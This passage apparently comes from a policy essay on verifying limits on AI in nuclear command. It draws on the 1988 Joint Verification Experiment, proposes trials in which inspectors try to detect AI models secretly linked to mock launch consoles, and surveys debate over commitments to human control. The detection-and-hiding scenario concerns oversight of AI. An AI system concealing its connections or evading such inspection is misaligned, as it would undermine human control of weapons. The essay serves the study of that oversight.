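Executive policy can change with less warning. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The stated purpose was to make AI respect the chain of command, but a president could loosen a directive just as quickly. According to AI Frontiers, governments can also change or ignore laws.

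How much outsiders can learn from a law also depends on the country. In the United States, officials sometimes leak, journalists publish what they learn and courts can rule against the government. Outsiders would learn less from a similar law in China or Russia, because officials there have fewer safe ways to report a violation. If both sides passed identical laws, the United States would therefore give away more information than it received.

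### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

Soviet officials preferred distant seismometers, which record how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. American officials preferred CORRTEX, which measures the length of an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb by sending pulses down it and timing the echoes. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the explosion's power. CORRTEX requires people and equipment at the rival's test site, where the visitors might also learn something about the bomb's design.

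In 1988 the two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists helped to measure an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists helped to measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. In 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods and provided for equipment to protect secrets about the bomb. The treaty took effect that December.

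A similar experiment for AI could use mock launch consoles that belong to neither side's forces. One team would secretly connect a model to some of them, and the other would try to find the connections using methods a treaty might allow. The two sides would learn how often inspectors miss a hidden link, and neither would have to expose a real command system.

Inspectors would need many trials. If they found all of 10 hidden links, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that their true detection rate was at least 74 percent. To show a rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence, they would have to find 59 out of 59. They would also have to examine consoles with no link, to see how often they raised false alarms. The result would apply only to the hiding methods tried by the team hiding the links, and each side might keep its best methods secret.

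Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange on AI and urge specialists to start technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They believe the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political, even though the available instruments are limited. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* also cites the 1988 experiment as an inspiration for research on verifying limits on AI development.

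The analogy is limited because the scientists of 1988 had a signed treaty and a quantity to measure, while no agreement yet defines which links between AI and a launch system would be forbidden. The mock consoles could help, since the two teams would have to agree on what counts as a link before the first trial.

### Whether unverified commitments help

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command unverifiable, and offers five principles for policymakers who bring AI into their own nuclear forces. The first is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command. This is sensible advice whatever a rival does, because a country that keeps an unreliable model out of its warning system reduces its own risk of false alarms. But this restraint cannot reassure a rival that does not know about it.

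Others think public promises can do harm. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that without benchmarks and a governance framework, commitments to human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* also considers assurances about a model's behaviour insufficient, and calls for barriers that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. According to Su and colleagues, officials from some non-nuclear states fear instead that a promise of human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

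The Soviet laboratory reports and the 1994 detargeting agreement both support the argument about false comfort. A false declaration does little harm to a government that merely welcomes it, but could do much more to one that cuts its intelligence effort or stops asking for inspections because of it.

A third group sees the promises as a start. Scharre and Depp (2026) call the 2024 American-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons "a valuable first step". Shanahan's *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) agrees that it was an important starting point but warns that the greatest danger may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe. The statement doesn't address that danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

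History offers some support for the hope that confidence-building measures can lead to inspections. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in Europe and said they might invite observers, but they did not agree to inspections. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm to inspections that none of them could refuse. Through the early notices, officials had practised exchanging information and learned which terms were too vague.

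Promises about AI have made less progress. Two years after their 2024 statement, the United States and China had not agreed on any inspections. The American-led political declaration on military AI from 2023 formally remains in place but seems to get little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. Manoeuvres were also easier to monitor, because observers could see tanks and count troops. A declaration about a launch console can prepare for inspection only if it describes something inspectors could later examine, such as a panel with no socket for an AI link.
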